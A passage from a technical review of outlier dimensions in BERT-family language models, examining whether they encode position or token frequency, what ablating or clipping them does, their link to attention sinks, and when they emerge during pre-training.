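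The last control also needs the intercept. Without c, the two tokens in the example are (1, 1) and (2, 2). Doubling a vector doubles all its scores and leaves their order unchanged, so a linear probe without an intercept couldn't separate the two tokens. Removing a useless dimension would therefore look like removing the position signal.

Luo and colleagues report none of these controls, and no later study appears to have run them on this probe. Some related work comes close:

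- *A single dimension.* *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) tests whether the outlier dimension with the highest variance is enough to classify sentences in fine-tuned models. The method tries 201 cut-off points on that dimension and keeps the best. A cut-off does the work of an intercept, so the test avoids the problem above. In BERT and RoBERTa the one dimension was insufficient for most tasks, but none of the tasks was to predict position.
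- *Centred hidden states.* Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, subtract the overall mean from the hidden states and then average over many texts at each slot. Whatever differs between these averages is the positional part. In BERT it occupies about 12.5 independent directions, averaged over the layers.
- *Differences between class means.* Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, rank dimensions without a probe. They average the hidden states for each class and add up the differences between the averages, so a constant dimension scores exactly zero. They applied this to grammatical properties such as number and tense in multilingual BERT, and not to slots.

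Song and Zhong found that BERT's positional information occupies more than one direction, so it can't be confined to a single coordinate. Their result doesn't show how much of that information lies in dimension 557, because a direction can combine many coordinates and they don't report the coordinates separately. Plotting their per-slot averages at that dimension would answer the question.

Antverg and Belinkov also found that, in some tests, one kind of probe did better with a deliberately bad ranking of dimensions than another kind did with its best ranking, so a probe's accuracy partly depends on the classifier. When they modified the top-ranked dimensions, they found that the dimensions that best predicted a property were not always the ones the model used for it. So even a properly controlled position probe would not show whether BERT uses the information the probe finds.

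### Position 0 and full stops

For each layer, Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the dimension with the highest variance for 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia, using separate colours for tokens at position 0, full stops and everything else. In many layers the values formed two clear groups, one of which corresponded to a particular token or position. BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet all had dimensions that reacted strongly to position 0, to full stops or to both.

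This evidence doesn't depend on a probe, so the missing intercept doesn't affect it. It suggests a much coarser signal than a token's exact position. Full stops occur at many different positions, so a dimension that reacts to all of them can't encode a running count of tokens. It could mark boundaries in the text or very common tokens.

They also compared whole hidden states. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens at position 0 had a mean cosine similarity above 0.99. For tokens at other positions, the mean was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. They don't give these figures for BERT.

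The 0.99 similarity is much less surprising in RoBERTa than in GPT-2 if Timkey and van Schijndel kept RoBERTa's start marker. GPT-2 doesn't normally add a start marker, so different texts begin with different words, and something about being first must make their hidden states nearly identical. RoBERTa's tokenizer normally puts the same marker at the start of every text, so keeping it would mean comparing a token with itself in the same position. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes texts with a start marker from a similar comparison for this reason.

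### Token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues tested a different property. They ran the validation set of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through the uncased BERT-base and recorded each token's value at dimensions 308 and 381 after every layer. They then correlated these values with the token's frequency in a corpus similar to BERT's training data, made from BookCorpus and a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. Both outlier dimensions had much higher correlations than randomly chosen ones, but in different layers:

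- At dimension 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers and fades towards the top.
- At dimension 381, it is close to zero in the first and last layers and high in the middle, especially in layers 4 to 6. With special tokens included, it stays high until layer 9.

Leaving out [CLS] and [SEP] didn't change the overall trend. The correlation peaked at about 0.5, so frequency accounts for at most about a quarter of the variance. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the peak dropped to 0.3.

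Puccetti and colleagues compared these patterns with the damage from removing each dimension and distinguished two types of outlier. Removing dimension 381 does the most harm in the layers where its correlation with frequency is highest, and the same is true of dimension 588 in RoBERTa. Removing dimension 308 does the most harm near the top layers, where its correlation has mostly disappeared, and dimension 77 in RoBERTa shows the same inverse pattern except at layer 4. If the dimensions mattered to the model only because they encoded frequency, 308 and 77 should not show this pattern.

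A few tokens, such as *the* and the comma, are far more common than the rest, so they strongly influence a Pearson correlation with raw frequency. A dimension that reacted only to punctuation and a few function words could therefore correlate highly with frequency without representing it across the vocabulary.

In 1,500 WikiText sequences, Puccetti and colleagues also found that tokens with high values at the outlier dimensions tended to receive more attention from other tokens. For random dimensions, this correlation was about zero. The correlation remained when special tokens were removed, though it became less stable across heads. The outlier dimensions may therefore be related to frequency, to attention or to something that affects both, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out such a third factor. They also don't report a correlation with slot number, which would have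 allowed a direct comparison with the position account.

RoBERTa is best for that comparison, because Puccetti and colleagues and Luo and colleagues studied different BERT-base models. Both groups examined dimensions 77 and 588 of the same published RoBERTa model. Luo and colleagues connected them with position, and Puccetti and colleagues connected them with frequency. Both could be right, since a dimension can vary with more than one property.

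*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that outlier dimensions in the last layer of many modern language models favour the prediction of frequent words, and that the other dimensions can together outweigh them when a rarer word is needed. This finding concerns the frequency of the *predicted* token, whereas Puccetti and colleagues measured the frequency of the input token, so it makes a connection with frequency more plausible but doesn't confirm their correlations.

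*An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) compares average hidden states in English and multilingual BERT, using 10,000 randomly selected representations. The English model has an obvious outlier and the multilingual one has no major outliers, although Kovaleva and colleagues did find outlying LayerNorm parameters in it. Multilingual BERT also has learned position embeddings and a [CLS] token in slot 0. Those two features therefore aren't enough to produce a large average value at one coordinate. (An average could still hide a dimension with large values of both signs.)

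### Why [CLS], first position and frequency are hard to separate

BERT's slot 0 always contains [CLS], which is also one of the most frequent tokens in training. For most training steps, it makes up at least one token in every 128. An extreme value in slot 0 could therefore come from the slot's position embedding, the token embedding of [CLS], or the token's high frequency.

Puccetti and colleagues left special tokens out of their analysis, which avoids the overlap between frequency and position but does not resolve it. Attention has already mixed information from [CLS] into the other tokens by the time its hidden state is discarded. Full stops raise a similar difficulty because they are frequent and mark the ends of sentences.

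A different design or training procedure could break the connection between [CLS] and the first position. In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) replace the position-based part of the attention score with separate learned values whenever [CLS] is involved. They do this because [CLS] should summarise the whole sentence, and treating it as an ordinary first word could bias it towards the words next to it. Lequeu and colleagues start each training input at a random position embedding, so a given token is not always paired with the same one. In a model trained this way, one could test whether an outlier follows [CLS] or a particular position embedding.

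The most direct experiments are on left-to-right language models and concern two related phenomena, attention sinks and massive activations. An attention sink is a token that receives a very large share of the attention from other tokens. A massive activation is an extremely large hidden-state value that appears only at particular tokens or positions, whereas BERT's outlier dimensions are extreme for nearly every token. Both are common at the start of a text, where many of these models also have a fixed start token.

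Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, separated the two by swapping the start token with the token in 16th place. They then counted the attention heads whose average attention to a position was above 0.3:

| Model | 1st position, normal order | 1st position, after swap | 16th position, normal order | 16th position, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 0% | 76% |
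| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 0% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 17% | 0% | 64% |

When the start token is moved, the attention sink moves with it. In the two Llama models, a sink also remains at the first position, whatever token is there. Massive activations show a similar trend. So token identity and first position both have an effect, but their relative importance depends on the model.

Training explains some of these differences. When Peng and colleagues removed the start token, the sink in Mistral almost vanished, while in the Llama models only the first two layers changed much. They attribute this to Mistral's sliding attention window, which moves past the start of a long text, so the first position isn't always available during training. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trained models with and without a fixed start token. If the start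 token had always come first in training, removing it later also removed the sink. Models trained without a start token still formed a slightly weaker sink at the first position. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that removing the start token eliminated massive activations in three older models from Google's Gemma family but only reduced their size in three Gemma 3 models.

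BERT always had [CLS] in slot 0 during training, much like the fixed start token in Barbero and colleagues' models. This similarity is only weak evidence that BERT's unusual values at slot 0 depend on [CLS] more than on the position embedding, because the effect of first position in those models comes largely from the causal mask, which BERT lacks. With the mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output contains no information from other tokens. When Kiya and colleagues forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, the share of Llama-2 heads in which it was also a sink rose from 1% to 84%. Changing the position encoding of the first token's key had little effect.

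*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) extends this explanation to full stops and line breaks, which are nearly as isolated as the first token in several attention heads. That could explain why GPT-2 has dimensions that react to both position 0 and full stops. In BERT, the token at position 0 can attend to the whole input from the first layer onward, so its isolation can't come from an attention mask.

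The corresponding experiment on BERT would move [CLS] to slot 15, put an ordinary word in slot 0 and measure the outlier dimensions at both positions. Repeating it with common and rare words in slot 0 would also test whether word frequency affects those dimensions. No such experiment appears to have been published. Its results would need careful interpretation, because [CLS] was always in slot 0 during BERT's training and the unfamiliar input might itself affect the measurements.

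## What happens when the outlier dimensions are removed

Probes can't show whether BERT uses the outlier dimensions, so researchers have set those dimensions to zero and measured the effect. The results seem to conflict. Zeroing two dimensions inside the model makes its predictions much worse, but zeroing the same dimensions in vectors taken from the model does almost no harm and sometimes helps.

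### Zeroing the LayerNorm parameters

Kovaleva and colleagues set γ and β to zero at one dimension in the output LayerNorm of every layer. LayerNorm multiplies each normalized value by γ and adds β, so that dimension of the hidden state is 0 for every token after every layer. Setting part of a model to a fixed value is called ablation. In BERT-base, each dimension has one γ and one β in each of the 12 layers, so ablating dimensions 308 and 381 changes 48 of about 110 million parameters.

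The effect of removing the outlier dimensions was measured on masked-word prediction in WikiText, with 15% of the tokens hidden. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word. The control removes the same number of randomly chosen dimensions and averages the loss over 1,000 runs.

| Model | Parameters zeroed | Intact | Random dimensions | Worst single outlier | All outliers |
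|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.44 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.87 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 3.21 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 5.23 | 7.85 |

In multilingual BERT, for instance, the worst single outlier raises the loss from 1.93 to 3.21, and all three together raise it to 6.92. In terms of perplexity, BERT-base goes from about 10 to 93 and RoBERTa from about 7 to 2,600. (The paper's text attributes a nearly fourfold rise in RoBERTa's loss to 24 parameters, but its table shows that this takes both dimensions, or 48.)

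In a test passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, the intact RoBERTa restored four of six masked words and predicted plausible words for the other two. Without its two outlier dimensions, it filled the gap in "comedy, …, and horror" with "dinner" and replaced words that were not masked.

Kovaleva and colleagues found similar effects in other kinds of Transformer. Ablating two dimensions raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA's generator and from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet. GPT-2 has no LayerNorm at the end of a layer, so they zeroed weights in the feed-forward network's output instead. Zeroing one dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but zeroing six together multiplied perplexity by more than 300. The XLNet result matters for the position account because it shows that a model can depend heavily on a few dimensions without having BERT's kind of position embeddings. XLNet instead handles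 position through relative distances inside attention.

### Effects on fine-tuned models

Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and ablated the outliers afterwards. Puccetti and colleagues repeated this with five fine-tuning runs per task. The table gives changes in points for the original experiment, and the mean and standard deviation for the replication:

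| Task | Intact | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both | Replication: intact | Replication: without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | 89.0 ± 0.3 | 35.7 ± 15.3 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | 56.9 ± 1.5 | 15.9 ± 4.2 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | 84.5 ± 0.2 | 58.4 ± 3.3 |
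| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | 92.8 ± 0.5 | 76.0 ± 2.4 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 87.2 | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 | 84.3 ± 1.1 | 55.1 ± 16.3 |

Ablating random pairs changed the scores by at most about a point. The replication confirms the effect, but the large spread on STS-B and MRPC makes a figure from one run, such as −44.1, imprecise.

On SST-2, BERT's performance drops little when one dimension is removed and a lot when both are, so each can partly compensate for the other. Removing 308 damages masked-word prediction more than removing 381 does (a loss of 3.32 against 2.44), but removing 381 does more damage on MNLI. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning offsets part of the damage from removing 308 because it mostly changes the upper layers, where 308 matters most.

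RoBERTa is even more sensitive. In the replication, ablating dimensions 77 and 588 reduced its MNLI accuracy from 87.6% to 44.9%. On QNLI, a task with two possible answers, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 50.6%, about the level of guessing. Puccetti and colleagues found a milder effect in a Transformer trained on images, whose accuracy on a 100-class task fell from 92.5% to 84.9%.

The damage nearly disappears if both outliers are ablated before fine-tuning. BERT-base then lost 1.6 points on STS-B, 1.4 on MNLI and at most 2.9 on any task. Differences this small are hard to interpret. On RTE, a small inference task, ablating 308 alone lowered the score by 5.1 points, ablating 381 alone raised it by 4.0, and ablating both lowered it by 0.7. But the recovery shows that BERT can learn these tasks without the two dimensions, and that the severe losses come from removing something the already trained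 weights depend on.

### Size, location and layer

Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether the outliers matter only because their parameters are large. Zeroing the 24 LayerNorm pairs (γ and β at one dimension in one layer) with the largest biases anywhere in BERT-base raised the loss to 3.42, and zeroing those with the largest scaling factors raised it to 2.74. Zeroing the 24 pairs at dimensions 308 and 381 raised it to 4.53, so they concluded that the outliers' recurrence at the same dimensions across layers matters as well as their size.

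The comparison is less clean than it looks because the sets probably overlap. In eight of the 12 layers, the largest bias belongs to 308 or 381, and in layers 8 to 11 the largest scaling factor belongs to 308. Part of the damage from "merely large" parameters is therefore probably damage to the outlier dimensions. The experiment still shows that zeroing a dimension in every layer is worse than zeroing it in some of them, which the results by layer confirm:

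| Layers in which both outliers are zero | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.30 |
| 1 | 2.33 |
| 12 | 2.40 |
| 11–12 | 2.67 |
| 9–12 | 2.81 |
| 7–12 | 2.87 |
| 1–12 | 4.53 |

Removing the outlier dimensions from only the top six layers does about a quarter as much damage as removing them from every layer. Removing them from layer 1 alone has little effect, probably because the later layers can restore the missing values with their own biases and weights.

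In preliminary experiments, Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed the outlier dimensions in the input embeddings and found no significant change in performance. This counts against the position account, because if dimension 308 mattered for carrying a signal from the position embeddings, removing that signal at the source should reduce performance. However, they give no figures, and the test leaves position information in the other 766 dimensions intact.

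### Zeroing the dimensions in finished vectors

Luo and colleagues ran the model normally, extracted its hidden states and then set the outlier dimensions to zero, which they call clipping. They were mainly interested in anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions, which they measured by the average cosine similarity between random tokens. After clipping, this average was near zero for BERT and RoBERTa, so their hidden states had become close to isotropic.

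A small calculation shows why one dimension can have this effect. Suppose every token has a value of 10 in the outlier dimension and the squares of its other values add up to 200, so the squared length of each vector is 300. For two unrelated tokens whose other values have a dot product of 0, the cosine similarity is 100/300, or 0.33. For two related tokens whose other values have a dot product of 100, it is 200/300, or 0.67. Clipping changes these similarities to 0 and 0.5, which widens the gap between the two pairs from 0.33 to 0.5.

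Timkey and van Schijndel's figures fit this pattern. In BERT's layer 11, the average cosine similarity between random tokens was 0.506, and all the dimensions except the largest together contributed only about 0.06 of that.

Clipping also improved several tests that use cosine similarity directly:

- *Sentence similarity.* Luo and colleagues averaged each sentence's token vectors and compared the cosine similarities with human ratings. On STS-B, the rank correlation (times 100) rose from 58.61 to 63.06 for BERT and from 56.60 to 60.61 for RoBERTa. Both models improved on all seven datasets, though some of the gains were tiny.
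- *Word senses.* The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa. Luo and colleagues chose the best layer and similarity threshold on the same data that they used for scoring, so gains of this size are weak evidence.

The paper's conclusion that clipping leads to "uniformly better results" is too strong. In its appendix, distilled BERT got worse after clipping on five of the seven sentence-similarity datasets, and its STS-B score fell from 59.65 to 56.62.

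Luo and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the averaged vectors, keeping the language model's parameters fixed. Clipping made almost no difference:

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB (film reviews) | SST-5 (five-level sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.9% → 85.4% | 86.8% → 86.4% | 46.2% → 46.1% |
| RoBERTa | 88.4% → 88.7% | 91.5% → 91.6% | 46.9% → 47.0% |

### Why ablation and clipping give different results

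The best comparison is on RoBERTa, because both groups zeroed dimensions 77 and 588 of the same published model. On SST-2, ablation reduced accuracy from 95.0% to 68.8%, while clipping barely changed it.

Clipping edits a vector after the model has computed it, so the other 766 values are unchanged and still include whatever the outlier dimensions contributed in earlier layers. Ablation changes the input to every later layer, so attention and the feed-forward networks produce different values in the other dimensions too.

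LayerNorm can spread the damage to the other dimensions. In the example above, zeroing the outlier reduces the vector's squared length from 300 to 200. If a LayerNorm came next, it would divide by a smaller standard deviation and make all the other normalised values about 22% larger, but the weights applied to those values would still be fitted to the old scale.

The two studies also differ in training. Luo and colleagues trained their classifiers on the clipped vectors, so the classifiers could adapt. Kovaleva and colleagues mostly ablated models without training them further, and when they did fine-tune afterwards, performance largely recovered. Their ablation in layer 12 alone comes closest to clipping because only the output layer follows it. That ablation raised the loss by just 0.10.

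Timkey and van Schijndel compared each dimension's influence on the model's predictions with its contribution to cosine similarity. To measure influence, they zeroed γ and β for one dimension at a time in each of the last four layers and used KL divergence to measure how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had almost no influence on predictions. The mismatch was much milder in BERT.

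A dimension can dominate a similarity score just because its values are large. But a dimension with a small effect in the final layer can still matter in other layers, as XLNet's large loss after ablation in all layers shows.

### The effect on attention

Puccetti and colleagues suggest that ablating the outliers harms BERT partly by disrupting attention. In many BERT heads, nearly every token attends strongly to the same few tokens, often [CLS], [SEP] or punctuation. This pattern appears as bright vertical stripes in a plot of a head's attention weights, where each row is a token that attends and each column is a token that receives attention. When Puccetti and colleagues ablated the outliers and plotted layer 10 for an example from MNLI, the stripes vanished.

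The formula for attention shows how a constant dimension could produce such stripes. Suppose that one dimension of the hidden state has the value c at every token. The query matrix turns it into a constant vector c·a, and the key matrix turns it into c·d. Let q(p) and k(r) be the parts of the query at position p and the key at position r that come from everything else. The score before softmax, leaving out the usual constant divisor, is

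(q(p) + c·a) · (k(r) + c·d) = q(p)·k(r) + c·a·k(r) + c·q(p)·d + c²·a·d

Softmax compares the scores of different keys r for one fixed query p. The last two terms don't contain r, so they add the same number to every score in the row. Adding t to every score multiplies every exponential by eᵗ, and this factor cancels:

e^(s(r)+t) / Σ e^(s(j)+t) = e^s(r) / Σ e^s(j)

The second term, c·a·k(r), doesn't cancel. It depends on the key but not on the query, so it favours the same keys for every token and produces a vertical stripe.

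For example, suppose 20 tokens have equal scores except for this term, which adds 4 to the score of [SEP] and 0 to the others. Every token then gives [SEP] about 74% of its attention. If ablation sets c to 0, the share falls to 5%.

The learned constants in attention's queries and keys behave the same way. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) splits the score into similar terms and identifies the query-side term as attention "solely based on key content". In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) tested the algebra on RoBERTa-large by replacing these constants with random numbers between −5 and 5. MNLI accuracy stayed at 90.6% when they replaced the key constants but fell to 41.0% when they replaced the query constants. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) builds the stripe-forming term into the model by adding a learned score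 for each key that is the same for every query.

The values in BERT's outlier dimensions vary slightly, which can strengthen a stripe. If the value at position r is c + δ(r), the score gains a term c·δ(r)·(a·d), which also favours the same keys for every query. When a·d is positive, tokens with higher outlier values receive more attention. This could explain the correlation that Puccetti and colleagues found between outlier values and attention.

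None of this requires the outlier dimensions to encode position. A constant has the same value at every position, and the other dimensions determine which keys get more attention because of it. Puccetti and colleagues also note that diagonal patterns are visible with and without the outliers. A diagonal beside the main one means that tokens attend to a neighbour at a fixed distance, which is one of the clearest uses of position in BERT. If those diagonals remain after ablation, some position information must remain too. But the plots cover one example and one layer, and a diagonal in which each token attends to itself could come from matching content.

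Puccetti and colleagues hypothesize that ablated models do badly because they can no longer focus on special tokens. One could test this by restoring the lost stripes, adding a fixed score to the relevant keys, and measuring how much performance returns.

### Which words an ablated model predicts

Using 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, Puccetti and colleagues found that removing BERT's outlier dimensions made it predict common words more often and rare words less often. RoBERTa behaved similarly and especially overpredicted its end-of-text marker.

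Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found the opposite in most of the eight left-to-right models they tested. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and compared its prediction of the next token with and without the outlier dimensions of the last layer:

| Model | Dimensions zeroed | Accuracy | Distinct tokens predicted |
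|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% → 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% → 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| Stable LM-12B | 23 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |

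Seven of the models predicted a wider range of tokens after ablation, and only Stable LM predicted a narrower one. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions, Pythia predicted just 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

They explain this through the last step of prediction, in which the model multiplies each last-layer value by a weight for each vocabulary item and adds up the results to get that item's score. A dimension that is always large adds a nearly fixed amount to each item's score, and in most of these models the amount is higher for common words. Removing the dimension takes away that boost, so the model predicts rarer words more often.

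Macocco and colleagues attribute the conflict with BERT to possible differences in architecture and in how the two groups identified outliers. A more important difference may be that Macocco and colleagues zeroed dimensions only in the last layer, while Puccetti and colleagues zeroed them in every layer. If zeroing them throughout BERT disrupts its use of context, the model can do no better than predict common words. Zeroing them only in BERT's last layer and counting the words it predicts would test this explanation.

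### Zero compared with the usual value

Ablation shows that BERT's trained weights depend on the outlier dimensions, but not what those dimensions encode, because zero is an unusual value for them. If a dimension is normally close to −10, setting it to 0 removes any information in its variation and also raises its value by about 10 for every token, and either change could cause the drop in performance.

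*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) points out that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes could badly damage a network, though in that paper's image networks, setting units to zero did less harm than setting them to their mean activation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods in language models. In five models whose average activations were near zero, the performance drops from the two methods had correlations of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. BERT's outlier dimensions are far from zero by definition, so the choice of method should matter for them.

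Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, ran the most informative comparison, though on left-to-right models and on extreme values at particular tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, they changed at most four values per input in a single layer:

| Replacement | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
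| Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |

The model's performance depended on these values being large but not on their varying, so Sun and colleagues concluded that they work as fixed biases. An experimenter who had only set them to zero could easily have assumed that they carried essential information about the input.

No one appears to have published this comparison for BERT's outlier dimensions. The closest result is from Wei and colleagues, who capped extreme values inside RoBERTa's feed-forward network instead of zeroing them. Reducing all values between 10 and 100 to 10 left accuracy on QNLI at 91.02%, but a lower cap reduced it to 85.93%. So accuracy didn't depend on the full size of the most extreme values, at least in that part of each layer.

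Replacing outlier values with means could also test whether BERT uses position information in an outlier dimension. One version would replace each value with the dimension's overall mean, and another would use the dimension's mean at that token's position. Both remove information about the particular token, but only the second preserves average differences between positions. If the second hurt performance much less, BERT would probably be using position information in that dimension. If neither hurt performance much, the dimension would be acting mainly as a constant.

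The published ablations don't measure how much order information the model loses either. BERT's score on CoLA, which depends partly on word order, falls sharply, but so do its scores on sentiment and sentence similarity. A more direct test would be to shuffle the words of each input and compare how much this raises the model's loss before and after ablation. A smaller rise after ablation would suggest that the model had become less sensitive to word order. The test would need a control model damaged equally in some other way, since shuffling has less room to raise the loss of a model that already predicts badly.

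## When the outliers appear during pre-training

An extreme position embedding and an extreme LayerNorm parameter can share a coordinate at the end of training regardless of which appeared first. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved during training, can show the order. Two groups have looked for outlier dimensions in checkpoints of BERT models, but they measured different things and neither measured position.

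### The BERT-medium run

Kovaleva and colleagues knew of no public checkpoints from BERT's pre-training in 2021, so they trained a model themselves. To save computing time, they chose BERT-medium, which has 8 layers and 512 dimensions. They trained it from random initialization on BookCorpus alone, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. At each checkpoint, they recorded the scaling factors (γ) and biases (β) of the output LayerNorm in every layer.

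Both γ and β began to diverge from their starting values after about 50,000 steps, around when the training loss and the perplexity on held-out text began to fall. The outliers then grew gradually. By the end, one dimension, 417, was more than three standard deviations from the mean in both γ and β, and the hidden states also had a spike in that dimension. The published BERT-medium has two such dimensions.

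Kovaleva and colleagues leave open whether the growth of the parameters and the fall in loss are causally related. They also suggest that the distance of the outliers from the other parameters might indicate when pre-training is complete. They had only a single run of a small model, so they could do little to test either idea.

### Warm-up as an alternative explanation

Puccetti and colleagues object that both events coincide with the end of learning-rate warm-up. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and training usually starts with a tiny rate that rises to its peak over the first several thousand steps. (Anna Rogers is an author of both papers, so the objection presumably comes from someone who knew the settings.)

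LayerNorm parameters will tend to spread out visibly towards the end of warm-up or later, whatever is causing the spread, because the learning rate limits how fast they can move. In the standard BERT recipe, the learning rate rises to 0.0001 over the first 10,000 steps. The optimiser, Adam, moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate per step if the gradient keeps pointing the same way. A parameter pushed in one direction throughout could therefore move only about 0.02 in the first 2,000 steps, 0.5 by the end of warm-up, and about 1 in every 10,000 steps after that. A bias like the −1.325 at dimension 308 in layer 1 of BERT-base would need at least 18,000 steps to reach that value.

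The fall in loss has a more interesting explanation, which comes from a paper about improving BERT. Luo, Xi and colleagues (2022), in *DecBERT*, trained 12-layer masked language models on Wikipedia and divided the loss curve of their ordinary BERT into four stages:

| Steps | Training loss |
|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | Falls at first |
| 1,000–8,000 | Stays on a plateau |
| 8,000–10,000 | Falls rapidly |
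| From 10,000 | Falls slowly until the end |

Until about step 8,000, the ordinary BERT's loss was almost the same as that of a model trained without position embeddings, so it was evidently still treating its input as a bag of words. It then learned to use position, and its loss dropped.

This fall in the loss also ended at step 10,000, when warm-up ended. But two variants make warm-up alone an unlikely explanation. When Luo, Xi and colleagues gave the first two layers causal masks, which make a model sensitive to order by design, the plateau shrank from around 7,000 steps to 3,000 with the same hyperparameters. When they replaced the learned position embeddings with fixed sine and cosine vectors, the plateau disappeared. The timing of the fall therefore depends on when the model has position information it can use.

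They suggest that the LayerNorm parameters in the BERT-medium run diverged during the same kind of fall in loss. If they are right, the outliers began to grow when the model began to use word order. This is the best published reason to think the two are connected in time, but it is an inference across two experiments. The DecBERT analysis covers the loss, not the LayerNorm parameters, and nobody has shown that the fall in Kovaleva's run had the same cause.

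The missing half of the comparison may once have been stored with the other half. The ordinary BERT and its position-free counterpart had validation perplexities of 4.28 and 353.97. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao reported 4.3 and 354.0 for their RoBERTa-base models with and without position embeddings. Both pairs were trained on English Wikipedia for 200,000 steps with batches of 256. Ziyang Luo is the first author of both papers, which may well describe the same pair of models. If so, the model with the plateau is known to have outliers in its hidden states at the end of training.

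### The MultiBERTs checkpoints

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) soon provided a better set of checkpoints. It released 25 versions of uncased BERT-base trained with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training data. For five of these models, it also released 28 intermediate checkpoints each, one every 20,000 steps up to 200,000 and then one every 100,000 up to 2 million.

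Puccetti and colleagues took the model with seed 1, which has outliers at dimensions 218 and 674. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI, ablated one or both dimensions and measured accuracy:

- Removing 218, or both dimensions, clearly reduced accuracy only after step 80,000. Removing 674 alone did not yet do so.
- The damage then grew fairly steadily until about step 1 million. By that point the intact model had reached 83.5%, and another million steps added only about one point.
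- After 1 million steps, accuracy without 218, or without both, slowly rose again, often with large differences between neighbouring checkpoints.

Puccetti and colleagues conclude that one of the two dimensions gains importance early and the other only after more training. The late fluctuations remained when they repeated the analysis with the same initial classification layer at every checkpoint, so that layer's random starting values did not cause them. They suggest that pre-training might be stopped when the damage stops growing. With one seed, it's hard to know whether the turning point at 1 million steps would recur.

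Warm-up lasted 10,000 steps in these models, so the damage appeared long after it ended. This shows that BERT's *dependence* on the outliers doesn't begin when warm-up ends, but it leaves open the objection to Kovaleva's result, which was about the *size* of the parameters. A LayerNorm parameter can become extreme before later layers rely on it, and the model's reliance on a dimension can increase after its parameters stop growing.

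The two outlier dimensions may have had extreme parameters before removing them did clear harm. Puccetti and colleagues write that the two outliers are the same for all the checkpoints of this seed, and the first checkpoint is from step 20,000. If both dimensions already had extreme parameters then, they had them at least 60,000 steps before the harm was clear. But the paper doesn't give the parameter values by checkpoint, and its definition of an outlier requires damage to MNLI accuracy, which was absent that early. Puccetti and colleagues could simply mean that they followed the same two dimensions throughout.

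Accuracy after fine-tuning is also an insensitive measure for early checkpoints, because a poorly trained model has less accuracy to lose and fine-tuning can repair some of its faults. Measuring how much masked-word loss rises when the outliers are removed, without fine-tuning, might reveal dependence on them before step 80,000.

The public MultiBERTs checkpoints start too late to show the beginning of the process. The MultiBERTs used the same batch size, peak learning rate and warm-up as the smaller DecBERT experiments. If the MultiBERTs' loss followed a similar course, they had learned to use position by about step 10,000, before the first public checkpoint.

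### Outliers in left-to-right models

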